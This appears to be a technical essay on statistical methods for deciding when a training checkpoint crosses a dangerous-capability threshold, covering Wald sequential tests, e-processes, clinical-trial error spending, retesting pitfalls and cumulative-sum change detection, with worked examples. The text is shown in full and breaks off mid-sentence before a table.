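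*The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) calculates the saving for a continuous version of the problem. With equal error rates, the saving is always between 36% and 75%, and it is 51% when both rates are 5%. Savings near 75% are unattainable in practice, since even a 70% saving requires an error rate of about two in ten million. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's sequential clearance test needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

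These are averages, and the test is slowest for checkpoints near the threshold, where a developer most wants an answer. At a true rate of 50%, about 29% of tests run past 268 attempts. At 45% or 55%, about 9% do. A developer will probably want to cap the number of attempts, as the method of Snyder and colleagues does. That method needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods, but it gives no verdict if the evidence is still weak after all the planned trials. A developer using such a cap therefore needs a default decision for undecided checkpoints.

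The developer can set different limits for the two errors. If it allows a 20% chance of a false alarm but only a 1% chance of a missed crossing, the test ends when successes are 8 ahead or failures are 22 ahead. The test then takes about 77 attempts on average for a model with a 55% success rate and 160 for one at 45%, while a fixed test takes 248. The saving is much smaller for the harmless checkpoint, at 45%, because these limits require far more evidence to clear a checkpoint than to raise an alarm.

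### What Wald's test does not promise

Wald's test controls error rates at true success rates of 45% and 55%, but the threshold is 50%. A model exactly at the threshold has an even chance of being classified as "below". Checkpoint 4 had 92 successes and 108 failures. The difference of 16 is enough for a "below" result in Wald's test, but the checkpoint does not pass the clearance test, which requires 87 successes or fewer.

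A developer who wants the sequential test to be as strict as the clearance test has to lower both rates. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a study of automated driving, also says that testers must set both rates more conservatively than the acceptable threshold to limit the chance that an unacceptable system passes. Here, the developer could test 40% against 50%. That takes about 130 attempts on average if the model's true rate is either 40% or 50%, but a model with a true rate of 45% would clear only about half the time. Testing 45% against 50% would clear such a model 95% of the time, but would take about 530 attempts on average.

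The result also depends on the order of the attempts. Checkpoint 2 finished undecided, with failures 12 ahead, three short of the 15 needed for a decision. But in about 64% of the possible orders of its 94 successes and 106 failures, failures would have reached that lead at some point and the test would have stopped. If the evaluation software runs all the easy tasks first, the test may stop at "above" before the model has tried a hard one. The evaluators should therefore shuffle the tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations, has an option to do this, but it is off by default.

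Shuffling does not make repeated attempts at the same task independent. In the earlier example of five attempts at each of 40 tasks, the score had a standard error of 5.4 points, about what 86 independent attempts would give. Wald's formula treats all 200 attempts as independent, so it overstates the evidence. If the threshold concerns ability beyond those 40 tasks, the developer can avoid overstating the evidence by using a test that treats each task's average as one result.

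When a test stops at a boundary, the score also tends to be exaggerated. Suppose a model reaches the upper boundary after 65 attempts, with 40 successes and 25 failures. Its score is 62%, but a model with a true rate of 55% could easily produce that result, because a lucky run of successes can end the test. A developer who needs an accurate estimate as well as a decision can stop when the margin of error is small enough. *Knowing When to Stop* favours this approach for most evaluations of language models, which aim to describe performance more than to test a hypothesis. A margin of 5 points either way requires about 384 attempts when the score is near 50%.

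### Tests that remain valid whenever they stop

Evaluators don't always follow a plan. A budget runs out, a manager asks for another day of testing, or someone tries different tasks after reading a striking transcript. Anytime-valid methods keep their error guarantee however evaluators decide when to stop, as long as the evaluators use only results they already have.

These methods are easiest to understand as bets. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model's true success rate is above 50%. They start with an imaginary $1 and, before each attempt, bet 10% of their current total on success at even odds. A success multiplies the total by 1.1 and a failure multiplies it by 0.9. If the true rate is 50%, the bet is fair, and if it is lower, the evaluator loses money on average, so a large total is evidence that the rate is above 50%.

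The running total is an e-process. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, define one as a quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, whatever rule the tester uses to stop. It also cannot be negative. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits how often it can grow large by luck:

P(the total ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if the null hypothesis is true

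For a 5% error rate, the target is $20, because a gambler in a fair game has at most a one-in-twenty chance of turning $1 into $20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who quit at $20 would end with more than $1 on average, and the game would not be fair. The likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-process for a model at the lower rate. A developer who uses it with a boundary of 20 instead of 19 can stop for any reason without exceeding the 5% false-alarm limit.

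The same idea can be used to build a confidence sequence, which is a range of plausible success rates updated during the test. The evaluator places a separate bet against every possible rate and at each point keeps the rates whose bets have not yet reached $20. With 95% probability, the range contains the true rate at every point during the test. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) contrasts this with an ordinary confidence interval, whose guarantee holds only for a number of questions chosen beforehand.

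This flexibility reduces power. At checkpoint 10, the 10% bet would finish at $6.08, well short of $20, although the same score passes the fixed crossing test. Even the best fixed stake, chosen with hindsight, would finish at only $7.14. If a model's true rate is 55%, the fixed test detects it 36% of the time with 200 attempts. Within the same number of attempts, a 10% stake reaches $20 about 12% of the time, and a 20% stake about 27% of the time. Confidence sequences are also wider than ordinary intervals. For checkpoint 3, one standard construction, which averages bets over all possible success rates, gives a range of about 39% to 62% instead of 44% to 58%.

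A developer can recover some of the lost power by lowering the target. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, explain that the 1/α target has to cover the worst possible e-process, so under the null hypothesis a particular one often reaches it much less than 5% of the time. They simulate the null hypothesis many times and set the target from how high the total climbs. For the 10% stake and a maximum of 200 attempts, the total reaches about $7 in 5% of tests of a model at exactly 50%. Lowering the target to $7 raises the chance of detecting a model at 55% from 12% to about 36%, which matches the fixed test. However, the developer can no longer continue the test past 200 attempts.

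### Uses in AI evaluation

Researchers have used sequential methods mainly to reduce the testing that ordinary benchmarks require. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied them to records from 206 models that handle both images and text. Stopping once the margin of error reached ±2.5 points reduced the testing needed by 80% compared with the full benchmark. The framework can also stop testing once the score is confidently above or below a set threshold, a rule that suits the checkpoint problem. It analyses results in batches, which is practical because evaluators usually run many attempts in parallel. Stopping early then saves computing power but may not save much time.

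Such savings can be greatest with large benchmarks. The full set in this experiment covered 31 benchmarks, whereas a dangerous-capability test with 40 long tasks may run out of tasks before the results support a decision.

*CELEUS* (2026) builds confidence sequences while choosing which questions to evaluate next. It uses smaller models to help predict results on unscored questions and corrects for errors in those predictions. It reached the desired precision with 54% to 62% fewer scored questions than the alternatives, which would be useful for tests in which experts grade long answers about laboratory work. However, Hsu and Shekhar found that picking questions at random sometimes beat their more elaborate selection rules.

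Zhou and colleagues apply e-processes to audits in which a tester searches for a model's weaknesses, choosing each case based on the result of the last. They run two tests at once, one assuming that the model has no serious weakness and the other assuming that the auditor's strategy will eventually find one. This is the burden-of-proof problem again, with a separate standard of evidence for each conclusion. Some of their audits reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. But passing shows only that this auditor's strategy failed to find a weakness, unless there is reason to believe the strategy would find any that exists.

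*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to monitor AI agents during a task and stop those likely to fail. On one dataset, the agent kept up to 90% of its original accuracy while generating 80% as much text. The method sets its alarm level using a few hundred past runs with known outcomes. A developer checking for a dangerous capability rarely has such data, because nobody knows which earlier checkpoints were truly above the threshold.

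### Why the test must restart at each checkpoint

In their basic form, Wald's test and confidence sequences assume that every attempt measures the same success rate. This assumption is reasonable for one saved checkpoint but not across a training run.

If the developer ran a single Wald test over the whole run, adding each checkpoint's attempts to the earlier ones, the test would end at checkpoint 1 with the verdict "below", because failures finish 28 ahead there. It would then miss any later crossing. Continuing to add results despite the verdict would not help much, because failures would be 56 ahead after checkpoint 7, and later successes would have to make up that deficit before they counted as evidence of a crossing. After checkpoint 10, the total would be exactly 1,000 successes in 2,000 attempts, which favours neither 45% nor 55%, even though successes are 28 ahead at checkpoint 10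 alone.

An e-process can handle a changing rate if its null hypothesis covers the whole run. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) does this for software that follows an object through a video, using the null hypothesis that tracking quality stays acceptable at every frame. The equivalent null hypothesis for a training run is that every checkpoint so far has a true rate of 50% or lower. The 5% limit on false alarms then holds for the entire run.

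The evaluator loses almost all the money on early results. With the 10% stake, the initial $1 falls to about 2 cents by the end of checkpoint 1 and to less than a hundredth of a cent by the end of checkpoint 10. A real crossing would then take a very long time to bring the total to $20. Monroy Muñoz and colleagues found that old frames could slow their test's reaction, so they based the size of each bet on recent frames only. This helps the evaluator bet more sensibly but does not restore money already lost.

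The straightforward remedy is to start a new test at each checkpoint, with the counts of successes and failures reset to zero. Based on the totals after 200 attempts, separate Wald tests would give "below" at checkpoints 1 and 4 and "above" at checkpoints 9 and 10. Some of the other tests would also have ended early, depending on the order of their results. Restarting discards the previous checkpoint's evidence about the current one, which methods designed for a moving quantity try to keep. Each new test also adds a chance of error, so limiting the error rate to 5% at each checkpoint does not limit the chance of an error somewhere in the run to 5%.

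## Repeated looks and error spending

A developer who starts a new test at each of ten checkpoints has ten chances to make an error. Suppose the model's true success rate stays at 45%, below the threshold. At any one look, it has about a 9% chance of scoring 50% or more by luck, which would trigger a false alarm under the plain crossing rule. If the looks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten looks is 1 − (1 − 0.09)^10, or about 60%.

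Requiring scores of 50% or more at two looks in a row cuts this to about 6%, because one lucky score is no longer enough. But it also delays the alarm, which on the running scores doesn't sound until checkpoint 9. Even if a model jumped to 70% between two looks, the developer would train it for one more interval before the alarm.

### When every look uses the same tasks

These figures assume that chance errors are independent from one look to the next. That assumption is wrong if the developer gives every checkpoint the same tasks and some tasks are harder than others. The table uses the earlier example of five attempts at each of 40 tasks, again for a model that stays at 45%.

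| Chance of a false alarm | All tasks equally hard | Same 40 tasks, threshold defined on those tasks | Same 40 tasks, threshold covers the wider skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| At one look | 9% | 5% | 19% |
| At least once in ten looks | 60% | 40% | 47% |
| Two in a row within ten looks | 6% | 2% | 25% |

In the last column, 45% is the model's success rate across all tasks of this kind. If the 40 chosen tasks happen to be easier than average, every score is too high, and a second high score adds little evidence to the first. The two-in-a-row rule then gives a false alarm in one of every four runs instead of one of every sixteen.

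In *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024), Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, who work on online experiments at Yahoo, give a limit on the false alarm rate that holds however the looks are related. Suppose each of ten looks has a 1% chance of a falsely high score, so that the average number of falsely high scores per run is 0.1. If the rule requires two high scores to raise an alarm, every run with a false alarm contains at least two falsely high scores, so at most 5% of runs can have a false alarm.

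That guarantee requires higher scores. The cutoff must be 117 successes out of 200, or 58.5%, at both looks for a model exactly at the threshold to have a 1% chance of reaching it at each look. If the looks were independent, scoring 55.5% twice in a row would be enough. The developer also has to account for the choice of tasks when calculating the 1%, or the limit will be wrong.

### How clinical trials divide the error

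Medical researchers faced this problem decades earlier. A board monitoring a drug trial looks at the results several times while patients are still joining, so that it can stop the trial early if the drug clearly works or does harm. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how repeated looks affect error rates. They asked, among other things, whether the chance of a false positive becomes noticeably high only after a very large number of tests.

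Even a few repeated looks noticeably raise the false-positive rate. For a test with a nominal 5% error rate, *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, reports a true rate of 14% after five equally spaced looks, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. With unlimited looks, a false positive is certain.

Statisticians responded by raising the standard of evidence at each look. They express a result as a z-value, the number of standard errors by which it exceeds the value expected if the drug does nothing. A single one-sided test with a 5% error rate requires a z-value of 1.645. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed one higher value for all *K* planned looks, and in 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a value that starts very high and falls. At look *k*:

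Pocock: *z* = *C*_P

O'Brien-Fleming: *z* = *C*_OBF × √(*K*/*k*)

The constants set the total error to its target level. For five looks and a 5% total, *C*_P is 2.12 and *C*_OBF is 1.75.

Both methods require equally spaced looks and a number of looks fixed beforehand, and trials don't always meet these requirements. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes a trial of a beta blocker in heart attack survivors. The trial's monitoring board had adopted O'Brien-Fleming boundaries for seven looks, but it scheduled its meetings by date instead of by the number of deaths. At the sixth look the z-value was 2.82 against a boundary of 2.23, and the board stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics later pointed out that the method's assumptions had not held exactly.

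That experience led to the error-spending function, which Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, introduced. The researchers choose in advance how much of the total error α they may have spent by the time a fraction *t* of the planned data is in. Two common choices roughly reproduce the earlier boundaries:

O'Brien-Fleming type: α(*t*) = 2 − 2Φ(*z*_{α/2}/√*t*)

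Pocock type: α(*t*) = α ln(1 + (*e* − 1)*t*)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *z*_{α/2} is 1.96 when α is 5%. The researchers set the boundary at the first look so that the chance of crossing it by luck is α(*t*₁). At the second look, the chance of crossing by luck for the first time is set to α(*t*₂) − α(*t*₁), and so on. They don't need to know how many looks will follow.

The University of Washington lecture slides *Interim Monitoring* work through a trial planned to run until 200 patients have died, with a 2.5% error rate. The board happens to meet after 58, 110 and 200 deaths. The O'Brien-Fleming type function gives boundaries of 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97 at those meetings.

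The next table shows both methods for five equally spaced looks and a 5% total, using Lan and DeMets's boundaries. It also converts the boundaries into scores for evaluators who test one checkpoint in five batches of 40 attempts and check the running total after each batch.

| | Look 1 | Look 2 | Look 3 | Look 4 | Look 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock z-value | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
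| Score needed | 67% | 62% | 60% | 58% | 57% |
| Error spent so far (Pocock type) | 1.5% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 4.3% | 5% |
| O'Brien-Fleming z-value | 3.92 | 2.77 | 2.26 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| Score needed | 81% | 65% | 60% | 58% | 56% |
| Error spent so far (O'Brien-Fleming type) | 0.001% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 5% |

The O'Brien-Fleming scores differ between looks, but they all correspond to the same lead of about 12.4 successes over half the attempts. That is a success rate of about 81% after 40 attempts and 56% after 200. By the last look the boundary is close to that of a single test, so researchers lose little by looking early. Pocock's final boundary is higher, which makes a real effect easier to miss, and according to the University of Washington slides, Pocock now recommends against his own procedure.

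*A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) reports that these methods are still the default in clinical trials and at large technology firms, and calls spending functions "heuristics". Spending functions control the total error, but they are not guaranteed to divide it across looks in the best way.

### Why the constants do not carry over to training

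The table works for one checkpoint tested in batches because each look adds data about the same success rate. Drug trials are similar because the drug's effect is assumed to stay the same. DeMets and Lan write the z-value at look *k* as the sum of the z-values from each separate batch, divided by √*k*. If every batch reflects the same effect, the sum grows faster than the noise.

Each checkpoint in a training run is a new model, so the developer can't simply add its results to earlier ones, as the pooled Wald test in the previous section showed. If the developer keeps the scores separate, the trial constants are too lenient, because each score can be wrong independently of the others. In a trial, by contrast, nine-tenths of the data at the tenth look was already used at the ninth, so the two looks usually agree and the tenth adds little chance of a new error.

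The statistician Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps a trial's total error at 5% (James Lind Library, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). The same threshold applied to ten independent checkpoint scores gives a total error of about 10%.

When a trial board sets a strict early boundary, the early data still count at the final look, which partly makes up for the strictness. A developer doesn't get this benefit at checkpoint 10, because only the 200 attempts on that checkpoint measure the model directly.

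The basic idea of error spending still works. The developer fixes a total error probability and gives each look a share of it. If the shares add up to 5%, the chance of an error at any look is at most 5%, whether or not the looks are related. The developer then has to decide which error to limit.

### Spending on false alarms or on false clearances

Suppose the developer limits false alarms to 5% over the run and gives each look an equal share of 0.5%. A model exactly at the threshold must score at least 119 out of 200, or 59.5%, to set off the alarm. The highest score in the running example is 57%, so the alarm never sounds.

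The rule also misses models well above the threshold. A model with a true rate of 55% triggers it 11% of the time at each look, compared with 36% for the uncorrected crossing test. At a true rate of 60%, the rule triggers 59% of the time and the uncorrected test 86%. A developer could follow this rule exactly, report a well-controlled error rate, and still train a dangerous model for several checkpoints without noticing.

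Limiting false clearances has the opposite effect. With the same 0.5% shares, a checkpoint is cleared only if it has at most 81 successes in 200 attempts (40.5%). None of the ten qualifies, so the developer escalates at checkpoint 1 and remains escalated. Increasing the attempts per look from 200 to roughly 350 would restore the earlier chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is 40%.

A developer can do better by dividing the error unequally. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, consider medical software whose developer keeps proposing new versions, each of which must pass a test before use. With alpha-recycling, when a version passes, its share of the error goes to the next test. A developer who expects every version to pass should therefore give the first test the whole error allowance.

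The developer tests the first checkpoint at the full 5% level. If it clears, the developer tests the second at 5%, and continues until a checkpoint fails to clear. No error allowance is then left for further tests, so the extra safeguards stay on for the rest of the run. The total chance of a false clearance is at most 5%, because the developer can't clear any model that has crossed the threshold without clearing the first one that did, and the chance of clearing that one is at most 5%.

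On the running scores, checkpoint 1 clears and the developer escalates at checkpoint 2, as with the uncorrected clearance test. This rule suits a capability that mostly rises, since early clearances are the most likely to be right. But one unlucky score prevents any later clearances. A model that stayed at 40%, far below the threshold, would have only about a 22% chance of clearing all ten looks.

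In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) run a series of tests with no planned end on control policies trained in simulation, before the policies are used in the real world. At a constant 5% per test, the sum of the error chances reaches 100% after 20 tests, so it guarantees nothing. They instead release 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of a total error budget, and these shares never add up to more than the total. When a policy passes, its share carries over to later tests, and part of the budget is reserved for tests that follow a failure.

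Under the simplest version of that schedule, without recycling, checkpoint 1 could have at most 85 successes to clear. It has 86, so it would not clear. By the tenth look, the limit would fall to 76, or 38%. A developer can use this schedule to keep the guarantee without knowing how long training will last, but clearance becomes harder as the model is likely to be improving.

### When strict early boundaries suit safety

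A developer could also spend the error according to how much of the planned training is complete. With an O'Brien-Fleming type function and a 5% limit on false alarms, an alarm would require a score above 70% at checkpoint 1 and above 58.5% at checkpoint 10.

This makes sense if there is good outside evidence that the early checkpoints are harmless, such as much stronger models having failed the same tasks. An early high score is then more likely to come from a broken test than from a dangerous model. The University of Washington slides give a similar reason for caution early in trials, when staff may not yet understand the protocol. Waiting is also more acceptable if the harm could happen only after release.

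It is a poor choice when training starts from a model already near the threshold, as reinforcement learning on a strong pretrained model often does, because the first checkpoint may already have crossed it. It is also a poor choice for dangers that exist during training, such as theft of the weights.

Spending the false-clearance error this way creates a different problem, because safeguards become easiest to remove when the model has had the most training. Clearance would require a score of 28.5% or less at checkpoint 1, which is cautious, but only 41.5% or less at checkpoint 10.

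### Separate boundaries for harm and benefit

Clinical trials usually require less evidence to stop for harm than to establish benefit, because waiting for equally strong proof would mean giving patients a harmful drug for longer. *Asymmetric Group Sequential Boundaries for Monitoring Clinical Trials* (DeMets and Ware, 1982) therefore combines O'Brien-Fleming's strict early boundary for benefit with one that makes it easier to stop early when a treatment seems useless or harmful.

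The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, shows why early stopping for harm matters. According to DeMets and Lan, the trial ended because of unexpected harm with less than 10% of the expected events recorded.

*Futility and harm bounds for overall survival monitoring*, from the trial-planning software gsDesign, describes a five-year cancer trial that allows a total error of 1.25% for declaring a benefit, with O'Brien-Fleming spending, and 10% for signalling harm, with Pocock spending. A harm signal leads at least to a pause and a review. If the drug cuts the death rate by a quarter, the chance of a harm signal is 0.04%.

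A developer can do the equivalent by requiring strong evidence for clearance and weaker evidence for escalation. But copying the 10% is not enough, because spreading it over ten looks lowers the alarm cutoff only from 59.5% to 58.5%, and the running example still never reaches it.

Changing which model the false-alarm limit applies to helps more. So far the 5% or 10% limit has applied to a model exactly at the threshold, where an alarm is hardly a mistake. If the developer instead limits false alarms for a model at 45%, a 5% total gives a cutoff of 54.5% and an alarm at checkpoint 10. A 10% total gives a cutoff of 53.5% and an alarm at checkpoint 9, the same as under the two-in-a-row rule. A model at 48% or 49% would set off more alarms, and whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

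gsDesign also reports that a 2025 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes finding a signal of harm from ruling out an unacceptable amount of it, much like the difference between a crossing test and a clearance test.

### Retesting until a result passes

All of these limits fail if the developer can keep testing until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a checkpoint's true rate is 53%. A single test of 200 attempts has an 18% chance of scoring it below 50%. If the developer runs up to five tests and accepts the first score below 50%, the chance of getting one rises to about 63%. A model at the threshold passes even the strict clearance test less than 4% of the time on a single try, but more than half the time it will pass at least once within 20 tries.

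Some drug manufacturers have retested batches that failed quality tests until they passed, a practice known as "testing into compliance". The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls this unscientific and tells firms to set the maximum number of retests in advance and not to change it after seeing results. A passing retest replaces the original result only if the laboratory clearly made an error. Otherwise, all the results count. BioPharm International also describes the practice as a serious abuse, but argues that the reaction to a 1993 court case about it turned a minor quality-control problem into a major one.

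Retesting is acceptable if it follows a rule set in advance. For example, a developer can decide that every checkpoint scoring from 45% to 55% gets another 200 attempts, and calculate the error rates of that plan. Those error rates no longer hold if the developer retests only the unwelcome results or discards them afterwards. An evaluator who finds that the test machine crashed at checkpoint 3 should rerun that test, but should also check for the same fault at checkpoint 4, where the score was reassuringly low.

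The chance of missing a dangerous model also depends on how the developer combines the results. If it escalates only when both tests reach 50%, it misses a model with a true success rate of 53% about a third of the time. If it always runs 400 attempts and pools them, it misses that model about 10% of the time. The FDA warns against averaging a failed result with later retests, because the average can hide how much the results differ. In its example, results of 80%, 85% and 105% average an acceptable 90% but may be unreliable. Chance can easily explain the difference between two evaluation scores of 51% and 46%. If the scores were 60% and 40%, the evaluators should look for a fault before pooling them.

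### Fixing the plan in advance

Developers can get the same effect as retesting by choosing when to look at the results. Adding a look after a high score creates another chance to trigger the alarm, while skipping a look delays it. DeMets and Lan report that deliberately abusing the timing of looks can double a spending function's error rate in a trial. With the usual functions, however, responding to a trend by more than doubling the number of looks had little effect.

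That tolerance comes from the overlap between looks in a trial, so a developer with separate checkpoint scores can't rely on it. If the developer has allotted a 0.5% error probability to each of ten looks, an eleventh needs its own allotment. E-processes let evaluators stop at any point in a single test, and *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses them to decide whether one update made a model better, worse or neither. The guarantee covers only that decision, so a series of updates still needs an overall error limit.

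Fixing the looks and cutoffs is not enough if the people training the model react to the scores. They might remove training data related to the tasks the model passed, so the next score falls while the wider skill remains. Feng and colleagues limit this by telling developers only whether a version passed. With ten pass-or-fail results, the developer could still end up running any of 1,023 tests, depending on earlier outcomes, and a simple correction has to divide the 5% among all of them. *Don't Forget the Psychology in Analyses of Psychological Data* goes further and recommends keeping research staff unaware of interim results. A developer could have a separate team hold the scores and tell the training team only when to escalate.

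People may still overrule the plan. The board in the beta-blocker trial stopped the trial only after long discussion, and DeMets and Lan treat boundaries as guidelines because a board must also consider side effects and outside evidence. They point out that continuing after a result crosses the boundary can only reduce the chance of a false positive, so ignoring the boundary is a cautious choice in a trial for benefit. A developer who ignores an alarm also reduces false alarms, but misses more real crossings of the capability threshold.

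## Detecting a capability that rises during training

Error spending limits the chance of a mistake over a whole run, but each decision still depends on one checkpoint's 200 attempts. Together, the scores of 49%, 52%, 48% and 53% at checkpoints 5 to 8 are better evidence of a rise than any one of them alone. Change detection uses this combined evidence by searching the whole series for a shift that may have happened at an unknown time.

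*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces change-detection methods to Walter Shewhart, who plotted measurements from a factory production process and raised an alarm at the first one outside preset limits. The plain crossing rule works the same way, with a single limit at 50%. A Shewhart chart uses only the newest measurement, so it can be slow to reveal a small shift. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the measurements instead.

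### Time between false alarms and detection delay

Two averages measure how well a change-detection rule works. The average time between false alarms is the average number of looks before the rule raises an alarm on a model that stays below the threshold. The detection delay is the average number of looks from a true crossing to the alarm, including the look that triggers it.

Limiting the total probability of a false alarm makes sense for ten planned looks. When monitoring has no planned end, the rate of false alarms is a more useful measure. Under the plain crossing rule, a model that stays at 45% triggers a false alarm every 11 looks on average.

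### The cumulative sum rule

Page's rule keeps a running total *S*, which starts at zero. After each look, the developer adds the amount by which the score exceeds a reference value *k*, and resets the total to zero if it has become negative:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + score − *k*)

The alarm sounds when *S* reaches a set level. With *k* at 47.5 and the alarm at 10 points, the ten scores give these totals:

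| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 43 | 47 | 51 | 46 | 49 | 52 | 48 | 53 | 54 | 57 |
| Score − 47.5 | −4.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| *S* | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 8 | 8.5 | **14** | 20.5 | 30 |

The alarm triggers at checkpoint 8. The 51% result at checkpoint 3 does not trigger it, and the 46% result at checkpoint 4 only partly offsets the earlier result.

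The rule follows from the likelihood ratio. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the true rate is still 45% or has risen to 50%. A score from 200 attempts has a variance of about 12.5 (3.5 squared), and if the scores are roughly normally distributed, each one changes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by

(50 − 45)/12.5 × (score − 47.5) = 0.4 × (score − 47.5)

This is why *k* lies halfway between the two rates. Nobody knows at which checkpoint the rise began, so the rule uses the largest total over all possible starting points. It resets a negative total to zero because starting afresh always gives a larger one. The result is like a Wald test that starts again whenever the evidence favours "below", so low early scores cannot build up a negative total that later scores must offset. An alarm at 10 points means that the scores since some checkpoint are e^4, or about 55, times as probable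 at 50% as at 45%.

The best starting point also shows where to investigate. In the example it is checkpoint 3, so the evaluators should check what changed in both the testing set-up and the model between checkpoints 2 and 3.

### How long the rule takes

Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, calculate both averages with an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund:

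average looks until an alarm = (e^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1)/(2Δ²)

Here Δ is the true rate minus *k*, measured in standard errors, and *b* is the alarm level in standard errors plus 1.166. The added 1.166 allows for the total overshooting the alarm level. In the example, *b* is 10/3.54 + 1.166, or 3.99. A true rate of 45% gives Δ = −0.707 and an average of about 280 looks. A rate of 50% gives Δ = +0.707 and an average of about 5 looks, and a rate of 55% gives an average of about 2.

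The next table compares the rule with three others, assuming errors are independent from one look to the next. The middle columns show the average number of looks until an alarm.

| Rule | True rate 45% (false alarm) | True rate 50% | True rate 55% | Alarm on the ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score of 50% or more | 11 | 1.9 | 1.1 | Checkpoint 3 |
| Two in a row of 50% or more | 140 | 5.5 | 2.2 | Checkpoint 9 |
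| One score of 54.5% or more | 230 | 8.7 | 1.7 | Checkpoint 10 |
| Cumulative sum | 280 | 4.7 | 1.8 | Checkpoint 8 |

The cumulative sum does better than the two-in-a-row rule in every column. The 54.5% cutoff, set by dividing a 5% error rate across ten tests, detects a jump to 55% as well as the cumulative sum does, but takes nearly twice as long to detect a model that has just reached the threshold.

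The rule is less selective than the 280 looks suggest. A model that stays at 47% sets it off after about 24 looks on average, and one that stays at 49% after about 7, although both are below the threshold. With *k* at 47.5, the rule detects a rise above roughly that level, so it is better suited to starting a closer investigation than to stopping a run. Raising *k* to 50 reduces these false alarms, but a model exactly at the threshold then takes about 16 looks to set one off.

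Errors shared by every look do more harm, because the rule adds them up. In the earlier example, which used the same 40 tasks at every look, the choice of tasks alone gave the scores a standard error of 4.6 points. If the tasks are easier than average by that amount, a model at 45% sets off the alarm after about 5 looks. A model at the threshold can go hundreds of looks without an alarm if the tasks are harder by the same amount.

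### Why Page's rule is hard to beat

No rule has the shortest delay for every possible time of change, so statisticians compare rules by their worst cases. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed simple rules that become optimal in the limit. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a retrospective on Lorden's work, explains that this limit is reached as false alarms become very rare, and that Lorden's method covered Page's rule. Lorden's measure is the average delay for the worst time of change and the least helpful scores before it. For Page's rule, the worst case is a change that comes when the total is at zero, as Siegmund's formula assumes.

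Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that no other rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay, and that this holds exactly as well as in the limit. The proof requires independent scores that follow one known distribution before the change and another after it. Scores from a model that improves a little at every checkpoint don't meet these conditions, so the result supports trying the rule in training but doesn't guarantee that it is the best one there.

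Lorden's analysis also shows that making false alarms rarer adds little delay. When false alarms are already rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly the logarithm of the time between them, divided by the evidence each look provides after the change. In the example, a look at a model with a 50% success rate adds 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 to the log likelihood ratio on average. The developer could therefore double the time between false alarms by raising the alarm threshold from 10 points to 11.7, which would add about 0.7 looks to the delay. Using 400 attempts per look would double the evidence from each look and roughly halve the delay for the same false-alarm rate.

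A developer may prefer to fix the detection delay first. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, gives the example of antimony in drinking water, for which the US limit is 0.006 milligrams per litre. The level that requires action is known exactly, while acceptable levels cover a range. Mei therefore fixes the delay for detecting antimony at the limit, then looks for the rule with the fewest false alarms across the acceptable range.

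A capability threshold has the same form. To get an alarm within 3 looks on average once a model reaches 50%, the developer has to lower the alarm level to about 6 points. A model at 45% then sets off a false alarm about once every 50 looks, and the running scores set off the alarm at checkpoint 6.

### Starting from a probability

The Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev took a Bayesian approach in 1963. The developer assumes a probability ρ that the change happens in any one interval, provided it has not happened yet. After each score, the developer updates the odds that it has happened:

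new odds = (old odds + ρ)/(1 − ρ) × likelihood ratio of the new score

The alarm sounds once the probability passes a fixed level. If that level is 95%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, and under the rule's assumptions no other rule with the same chance of a false alarm has a shorter average delay. As before, the score's likelihood ratio is e^(0.4 × (score − 47.5)). With ρ at 10%, the probability that the rate has risen from 45% to 50% develops like this:

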